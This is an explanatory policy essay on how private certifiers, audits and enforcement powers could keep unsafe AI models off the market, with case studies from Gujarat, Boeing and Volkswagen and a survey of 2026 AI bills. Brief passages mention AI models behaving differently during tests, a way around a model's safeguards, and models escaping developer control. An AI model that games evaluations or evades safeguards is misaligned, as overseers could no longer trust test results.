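The best evidence on who should choose and pay a certifier comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, and each factory hired its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these arrangements for about half of 473 factories.

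For the factories in the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers visited a random sample of the factories soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

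Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The engineers' measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by faulty instruments. Even if every factory the auditors reported was over the limit, they passed almost nine in ten of the factories that broke the limit.

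Auditors in the treatment group were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time and were more truthful in the treatment group, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

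The trial cannot fully separate the effects of assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses, because the researchers introduced most of them together. The trial also concerned a quantity that an engineer can measure again a few weeks later. A government that wanted to use repeat measurements for AI would need a second team able to test the same model, and agreement on what counts as the same result.

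### Vehicle inspectors in New York

Private garages in New York State test cars for excessive emissions. The state caps what they can charge, which makes it hard for them to compete on price. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) used records of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages to find out whether the garages competed by being lenient.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, so they had less incentive to report honestly. Garages new to the market appeared to use leniency to win customers.

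The study was observational, and garages in crowded areas may see different cars. The researchers adjusted for the vehicles' characteristics but could not adjust for everything. Still, the finding about lost customers supports their explanation and matches the mechanism in the certifier example, where a failed client had a 30 percent chance of returning. With more certifiers to choose from, that chance might be 10 percent. Honesty would then be more profitable for a certifier with five clients only if the chance of being caught cheating were above 18 percent.

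Competition between certifiers is risky if the customer benefits from a lenient result. For example, a driver whose polluting car passes an emissions test avoids paying for a repair, while other people breathe most of the fumes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, but manufacturers' employees do much of the work. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a company's engineers examine and approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The company still pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

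Boeing designed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, which in December 2010 launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. American Airlines, previously loyal to Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets in July 2011. A month later, Boeing launched a 737 with new engines instead of the entirely new aircraft it had been considering, which would have taken years longer. It wanted existing 737 pilots to fly the new version without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

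The 737 MAX's new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single wrong reading could set it off. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the extension. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

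Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong sensor reading. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months.

A US House of Representatives committee blamed commercial pressure, conflicts of interest among the delegated engineers and poor oversight by the FAA, among other causes. Its 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 percent of the delegated engineers who responded said they had felt undue pressure and about 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. Much like a certifier with only one client, these engineers depended for their income on the company whose work they checked, and they also risked their careers.

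This does not mean the FAA should stop delegating. US passenger airlines had no fatal crashes for most of the decade before the MAX, under much the same system. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. AI regulators will face the same shortage of expertise, probably a worse one, so they will also be tempted to delegate. The more specific lesson is that the FAA's certificate was only as good as the information behind it, and Boeing controlled that information while standing to lose most from a delay.

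### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. American regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not move, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

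Even an honest certifier who ran the laboratory test correctly would have passed Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Regulators investigated why the Volkswagens' road and laboratory results differed, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

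Volkswagen later acknowledged to American prosecutors that its engineers had cheated because they had concluded they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter US emissions limits and also attracted enough customers. Cheating let the company advertise cars with a low price, good performance and low emissions, though it did not know how to build a car with all three.

Competitors had to match that combination without cheating. In January 2014, Mazda postponed a diesel car for the American market, saying it needed more time to balance fuel economy and performance. Nobody knows how much Volkswagen's supposedly clean cars influenced that decision, but Mazda's engineers were competing against results that Volkswagen had not actually achieved.

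The scandal cost Volkswagen more than 30 billion euros. The prospect of such a large penalty did not deter the company, presumably because the people responsible thought detection unlikely. The penalty also came years after the first sales, too late to protect competitors.

### When passing is cheaper than being safe

A standard changes developers' incentives through the test they have to pass. Suppose that actually meeting the standard costs a developer 2, while preparing only for the test costs 0.5. If two developers both meet the standard, each gets 6, as in the worked example. If one prepares only for the test, it saves 1.5, and suppose it also takes customers worth 1 from the other because its product is cheaper or arrives sooner. It then gets 8.5, and the developer that met the standard gets 5.

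A regulator that excludes every uncertified model still lets the rival avoid a cost that the honest developer bears, because both models have certificates. The rival stops gaining from this only if it expects to lose at least 2.5 through later detection. If the regulator detects one case in ten, the penalty has to be at least 25, more than four times what an honest developer earns from the model.

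Passing a test is probably weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for exhaust fumes, because no instrument measures a model's safety directly. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes research that Anthropic published in November 2026 on weaknesses in current evaluations. A test that counts refusals of single harmful requests may miss a model that refuses at first but complies as the user gradually changes the context. Models may also behave differently during tests.

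Closing the gap usually means testing under conditions the developer cannot predict, or testing the product in use. The EU took the second route after the Volkswagen scandal and, from 2017, required new types of car to pass an emissions test on the road. Either approach makes it harder to pass by cheating, but an unpredictable test also leaves an honest developer unsure in advance whether its work will be enough.

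### Regulatory markets

Governments could use private certifiers without letting AI companies set the requirements. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments decide what outcomes they want, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete for clients, write detailed requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations.

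Hadfield and Clark think a regulatory market could solve two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to turn general aims into precise rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have that knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should accept. Under the proposal, elected governments would set the acceptable level of risk and specialists would work out how to keep within it. A bank's private regulator might, for instance, build software that continuously samples the bank's transactions. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark works at Anthropic, a company that a private AI regulator would supervise.

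One objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, as drivers in New York did. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, answers that private regulators would keep their licences only if they achieved the outcomes set by the government. They would therefore have to compete on something other than how well they protect the public, such as finding cheaper methods.

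This answer works best where bad outcomes are frequent enough to count. A government can soon see whether one regulator's clients approve more fraudulent payments than another's. Judging regulators by results is much harder when the outcomes they are meant to prevent are rare disasters. If a careless regulator passed ten models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster within a year, it would have about a 90 percent chance of a clean record for that year. The government would also have to examine the regulator's methods, which requires some of the technical knowledge it was hoping the regulator would supply.

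*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make certification optional. Developers certified by an authorised private body would receive some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, but uncertified developers could still sell theirs. Exposure would therefore fall only as far as the threat of lawsuits led rivals to seek certification.

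### How to pay a private regulator

A private regulator that does its job well may find nothing wrong, which makes it hard to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways for a government to pay such a regulator. With a bounty, the government pays the regulator for each unsafe company it catches. With a "vigilant incentive", the government pays the regulator by default and takes the money back if the regulator fails to catch an unsafe company.

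In the model, a regulator is either careful or careless. A careful regulator spends 1 more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6, while a careless one never catches any. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to develop safely. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest are safe only if their regulator is careful.

With a government payment of 1.2, the regulator's net payoffs are:

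| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The third row determines the outcome. Under a bounty, a careful regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nobody to catch and loses the 1 it spent on being careful. A larger bounty doesn't help, because there are still no catches to reward. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator keeps its payment of 1.2, while a careless one forfeits it because the companies are unsafe and it fails to catch them. Regulators therefore gain from being careful as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1.

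Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy whoever was doing better. Under bounties, regulators stopped investing, and companies behaved as they would have without regulation. Under vigilant incentives, many regulators became careful in the dilemma zone that Han and colleagues had identified. Some did not, because once companies are safe out of habit, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2 (first row of the table). Regulators then relax, and unsafe companies can return.

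Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government agency that catches unsafe companies at the same rate. The agency deterred unsafe development more completely, but it also punished companies when the risk was low and the benefits of speed were high. In those cases private regulators gave up and did little harm. The comparison favours the market less if accidents hurt outsiders, because excessive caution matters little when that harm is large enough.

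The model leaves out the problem that the Gujarat trial and the New York study found. It matches companies with regulators, so a company can't look for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect that if the market set the fees, companies would pay more for regulators they thought would judge them favourably. A fixed government payment of 1.2 would then have to outweigh that extra amount.

The vigilant incentive also requires the government to discover failures that the regulator missed. New York State has started its own testing programme, but the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A government that could not find missed failures would pay careful and careless regulators the same amount, so the careless ones would profit more.

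### Certifiers in current AI laws

California has begun to create the institutions that a regulatory market needs. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Random Lengths News reports that Governor Newsom signed both and told state agencies to implement them quickly. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the state's November plan for mandatory independent testing.

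A register lets the state remove bad auditors, so auditors risk losing their licence. How much this encourages honesty depends on how often the state checks their work and on who chooses them. If developers choose their auditors, California would have the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, plus a register. The state could instead assign auditors from the register at random and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. With few qualified auditors, random assignment would offer less protection, because a developer would get the same ones repeatedly.

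Illinois has its own audit law, SB 315. Requiring an audit gives rivals and regulators information they would not otherwise have, but it keeps an unsafe model off the market only if the law also specifies what happens when the audit finds problems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Those tools, she said, include a duty to fix the faults testers find.

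The EU's AI Act already requires some products to have a certificate before they can enter the market. Certain high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, will need approval from a notified body under requirements that now take effect in December 2027. The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched an assessment service for these systems in October 2026. BSI is still seeking the designation it needs to issue the formal certificate, but it can help companies prepare in the meantime, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. BSI also sells voluntary assessments of chatbots and of risk management, so a company whose product it fails may also be a customer for its other services.

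CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, under which each is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The factories in Gujarat's control group also hired their own auditors. Limited access to employees is a further difficulty. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of the outside organisations OpenAI has invited to assess it from within, must involve the company before having substantive conversations with employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. This restriction leaves OpenAI with some of the control over information that Boeing had.

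Amodei's proposed mandatory testing comes closer to a pre-market standard. It would cover dangers such as misuse in biology and loss of human control, and the regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Like Hadfield and Clark, Amodei would have the government license any private certifiers.

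### The proposed standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to examine frontier models before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body would also be able to slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

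FINRA is private, but its power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In the game's terms, membership is a condition of market entry, and a broker that FINRA expels is excluded from the market and loses its business.

The AI companies have so far planned a body without that legal support. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end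 of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies originally wanted the federal government to take part. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

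The planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and certify auditors. As of late September, its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already tests some models. They also had not set out any enforcement powers.

Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though they might later if their models became capable enough. Any developer outside the scheme could release an untested model and take customers from its members, who would be as exposed to that competition as before. Some people in the industry worry instead that the founders could write standards that keep smaller competitors out.

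The power to certify auditors raises a problem that the Gujarat reforms avoided. In Gujarat, the regulator could check an auditor's work and had no financial interest in a favourable report. The planned authority would approve auditors, but the companies those auditors examine would help run it. In the certifier example, honesty was profitable only because the certifier feared losing its licence. If the authority's members could persuade it to withdraw approval from an auditor who failed their models, the same fear would encourage leniency.

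Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. On 4 December he was still calling for international standards, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A member whose model fails the authority's test can lawfully release it anyway, unless a government later gives the authority the legal powers that FINRA has or requires developers to join.

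## How enforcement keeps non-compliant systems out

A developer can still release a model that failed the test or was never tested. If nobody stops the release, rivals that comply lose as many customers to that developer as they would if the test did not exist. The exclusion probability (e) therefore depends on what a regulator can find out, what powers the law gives it, whether it is willing to use them and how quickly it acts.

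### The parts of the exclusion probability

Detection is the chance that the regulator learns that a system does not comply. Legal power is the chance that the law then allows it to refuse or withdraw the system, since a law may permit this for some breaches and only a fine for others. Willingness is the chance that the regulator uses the power it has. Speed is the chance that it acts before the system earns anything. Each is a probability given that the earlier steps have succeeded, so

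e = detection × legal power × willingness × speed

In the worked example, the standard was stable once e reached 0.125. Once e reached about 0.35, each developer complied regardless of what it expected the other to do. The figures below are invented.

| Regulator | Detection | Legal power | Willingness | Speed | e | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | Both comply |
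| Slow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.22 | Both comply, or neither |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.13 | Both comply, or neither |
| Reluctant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.07 | Neither complies |

The reluctant regulator differs from the strong one only in willingness, but that difference is enough to make the standard collapse. Better testing would hardly help, since even perfect detection would raise e only from 0.07 to 0.08, whereas raising willingness to 0.5 would raise e to 0.36. If all four parts are equal, each must be about 0.77 for e to reach 0.35.

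The weakness of the RoHS inspections was that they were slow, so products came off the market only after they had begun earning money. Delay also makes a regulator less willing to act.

### Why developers may not believe a threat to withdraw

Suppose a regulator expects a non-compliant model to do 5 units of harm to the public. Refusing the model before release would do 1 unit of harm, because customers would have to keep using an older one. Six months after release, hospitals, banks and software companies have built products on the model, so withdrawing it would do 8 units of harm. A regulator that chooses the less harmful option will refuse the model before release but allow it to stay on the market afterwards.

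A developer that foresees this can ignore the threat of withdrawal if nobody can stop the initial release. It also has a reason to spread the model quickly, for instance by offering it cheaply to companies that provide essential services.

Blocking a model before release is also politically easier than withdrawing it later, because an unreleased model has no users to defend it. After a withdrawal, people who lose the tool notice at once and complain, while nobody can point to the accident that the withdrawal prevented.

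The video app TikTok had about 170 million American users when Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban it unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and the app went offline for less than a day. President Trump then told officials not to enforce the ban and extended the delay several times until ByteDance gave up majority control of the American business in January 2026. The threat of a ban probably helped bring about the deal, but the government was reluctant to enforce it.

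Governments sometimes withdraw AI systems. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that in effect suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. The News International reported that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and customers regained access the next day (*What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

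The American case shows that a government can act within days against a leading developer. It is weaker evidence that a government would withdraw a model permanently, or withdraw one that had become hard to replace. The suspension lasted under three weeks and applied to Anthropic's most advanced models, so customers could presumably fall back on older ones.

The directive also did little to show developers that complying would protect them. Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, writes that it followed another company's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards rather than a systematic evaluation. He adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but drew a very different response, and that officials never explained what had made Fable 5 safe enough to return.

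Exclusion encourages compliance only if it falls mainly on developers that break the standard. Let g be the probability that the regulator wrongly excludes a compliant developer, which then also gets −1. In the worked example, a falls from 6 to 6 − 7g, and the matching test becomes

6 − 7g ≥ 7 − 8e, which means e ≥ (1 + 7g)/8

If the regulator wrongly excludes one compliant developer in ten, the e needed for a stable standard rises from 0.125 to 0.21.

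### When the examiner misses its deadline

A rule that requires an examination before release also needs a default for when the examiner runs out of time. The default can be refusal, which keeps the system off the market until the examiner decides, or release, which allows the developer to go ahead.

Suppose an examiner can finish four reviews every three months, catches 90 percent of the non-compliant models it reviews, and always refuses those it catches. Several models arrive at once, and each has a three-month deadline.

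| Models submitted | Reviewed on time | e with release default | e with refusal default | Longest wait with refusal default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3 months |
| 10 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.90 | 7.5 months |
| 20 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 15 months |
| 40 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 | 30 months |

With a release default, 40 submissions are enough to make the standard collapse. Developers could cause this by submitting many versions of a model or by all submitting in the same month. A refusal default keeps e high, but when most of a model's revenue comes in its first six months, a 15-month wait could ruin a compliant developer.

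Under a 1976 US law, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance, and could start if the agency did nothing. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the agency must now rule on the chemical's safety before the company can start. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the EPA had usually completed fewer than 10 percent of these reviews within 90 days. Some companies complained that the delays were losing them business to older chemicals or foreign competitors.

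Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the Food and Drug Administration spends on reviewers, and in return the agency aims to finish reviews by target dates. If it misses a date, the drug still cannot be sold until it is approved. A similar fee for AI would let the regulator hire more examiners as the number of models grows, but the regulator would then depend partly on the industry's money.

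### OpenAI's plan for testing without a veto

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Once the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would assess dangerous capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

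Legal power is zero in the formula, so e would be zero even if CAISI detected every fault in a model within a day.

Publishing the findings might also protect complying developers by turning customers against a rival with a bad report. If that won back a third of the customers a complying developer would otherwise lose, b in the worked example would rise from 0 to 2 and exposure would fall from 6 to 4. But the rival can release its model before CAISI has finished, when there are no findings to publish.

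*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique with the same title as the plan, examines the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Khan objects that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. She proposes either funding the centre according to the number of models it has to test or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She also points out that publishing a warning about a model does not prevent its release, and that damages awarded after a catastrophe do not undo it.

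OpenAI has serious reasons for withholding a veto. It wants to keep releasing models in stages and learning from their use, and it does not want one institution to act as gatekeeper. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from deciding whether a company can sell to its customers is a legitimate aim. She thinks the design works tolerably for most risks but worst for catastrophic ones.

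The order in which Congress enacted the parts would matter too. OpenAI proposes that federal law replace state laws on the same risks. Congress could preempt the state laws immediately, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests. Khan warns that in the meantime, developers might face no working regime at either the state or federal level.

### What CAISI can afford

Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for it to assess models systematically. He writes that organisations across the political spectrum agree the centre is understaffed, and he wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. An early House draft would have provided about that much.

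If five developers each released four frontier models a year, CAISI's current budget would provide $750,000 per model, with nothing left for its other work. A budget of $100 million would provide $5 million per model. Khan thinks computing power is the smaller problem, because running a finished model costs much less than training one. Qualified staff are harder to find, since anyone able to test a frontier model can earn far more at the company that built it. The centre also needs secure computers to test for classified threats.

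Khan writes that hiring testers from the developers is close to unavoidable but creates a conflict of interest. A tester who hopes to return to a company may hesitate to fail its model. She recommends rules that bar testers from evaluating their former employers' models and make them wait before returning to those companies.

Khan suggests that because there are so few developers, the government might examine them itself more quickly than it could license and supervise a new industry of private certifiers. Private certifiers make more sense when there are too many products for an agency to examine.

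### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems in its high-risk category, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Makers assess most of these systems themselves, as under RoHS, and only some need approval from a notified body. National authorities can later order a non-compliant system off the market.

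Where the Act requires a notified body's certificate, the default is refusal, because the maker cannot sell without one. But these duties are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery and medical devices. The technical standards makers were supposed to follow were not ready. Khan sees much the same problem in OpenAI's plan.

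Until those dates, e is zero under the high-risk rules, and a company that complies early bears the cost alone. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. A company can therefore avoid the assessment for a while by launching just before the deadline.

Frontier models come under separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also notify the European Commission when a model passes a threshold of computing power, but they do not need its permission to release the model.

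Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it for refusing. These are real legal powers over frontier models, but they apply mostly after release, when the Commission's willingness to use them is hardest to sustain. In early December 2026 the powers were only four months old, so there is little evidence of how readily the Commission will use them.

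### China's filing system

China requires something close to permission before launch. Since August 2023, a company that offers the mainland public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The regulator can reject a filing, and the company may not lawfully open the service to the public until its filing is accepted, however long that takes.

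Under technical requirements from 2024, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The company must also check samples of its training data for illegal content.

Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights, such as privacy. A model can pass without anyone checking whether it could escape its developer's control or help a terrorist make a weapon. The filing system is therefore good evidence that a government can make the release of chatbots depend on a test, but much weaker evidence that it could do so with a test for catastrophic risk.

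The regulator had accepted filings for 346 services by the end of March 2025. It does not publish its refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how many services it keeps off the market. It said it acted against more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. The campaign's targets included services that had never filed. This suggests that officials are willing to act, but also that many products reach users before officials act against them.

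Because the rules apply only to services for the public, they leave the research advantage of internal deployment untouched.

### American bills that require access

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the agency would offer guidance but could not make the developer follow it or delay the release. The bill does not specify what happens if the agency's tests are unfinished after 21 days.

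A developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model remained available without the agency's guidance. The Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to comply before enforcing the fine. A developer that gave access would not be fined, even if it ignored all the advice. At the minimum rate, six months of fines would total about $18 million, which is less than 2 percent of the revenue of a model that earned $1 billion in that time.

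Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a stricter bill in November. Under their American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with the option of another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. This would give the NSA the veto that CAISI lacks in OpenAI's plan, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could release the model if the government failed to finish its review in time.

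### American bills that allow emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the risk remained. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

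Under the bill, government-licensed private verifiers would continuously examine the largest developers and report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, which is quick enough to matter commercially. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

The bill's strongest power also depends on danger rather than non-compliance. If a developer skipped half its safety work, the Secretary could not suspend the resulting model under this power without evidence that it was about to cause a catastrophe. The developer would risk fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or about $180 million over six months for a single continuing violation. That is less than 4 percent of $5 billion, the minimum revenue for the Act's top category of developer. Such a fine may deter a developer, but a complying rival would still lose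 sales to any developer that chose to pay it.

A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October 2026 sets a similar threshold. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

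According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal judge before suspending the model and would bar every other agency from acting. An export control directive like the one that halted Fable 5 would presumably become unlawful. The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

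Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI fears that they would compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, as the New York garages did. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the passage on replacing state laws.

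The draft is narrower than the plan Anthropic says it is based on. Khan describes that plan, the company's June framework, as a regime like aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests. Under the draft, a failed test alone would not be enough for the government to do this. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, that the proposal lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". This description is accurate, but many models that failed a test would not pose an imminent risk of killing 50 people.

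The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It therefore seems unable to stop the launch of a new model, and by the time it applied, a rival would already have lost a good deal of business to that model.

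### Which rules can stop a release

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Power to stop a first release | If the examiner is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties begin December 2027 | Yes, though most makers assess themselves | System waits, where a certificate is necessary |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | No advance approval, but the Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal | No examination before release |
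| China's filing system | In force | Yes, for public services | Service waits |
| OpenAI's plan | Proposal | No | Developer may release |
| Warner's bill | Bill | No | Bill is silent |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | Bill | Yes | Developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Only for imminent catastrophic risk | No decision necessary before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Draft | Only for imminent catastrophic risk, by court order | No decision necessary before release |

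China is the only place in the table that already requires frontier developers to get officials' approval before opening a chatbot to the public. In the United States, Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, and in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models. The firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican president will still have to sign it or Congress will have to override his veto.

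### Legal challenges in the United States

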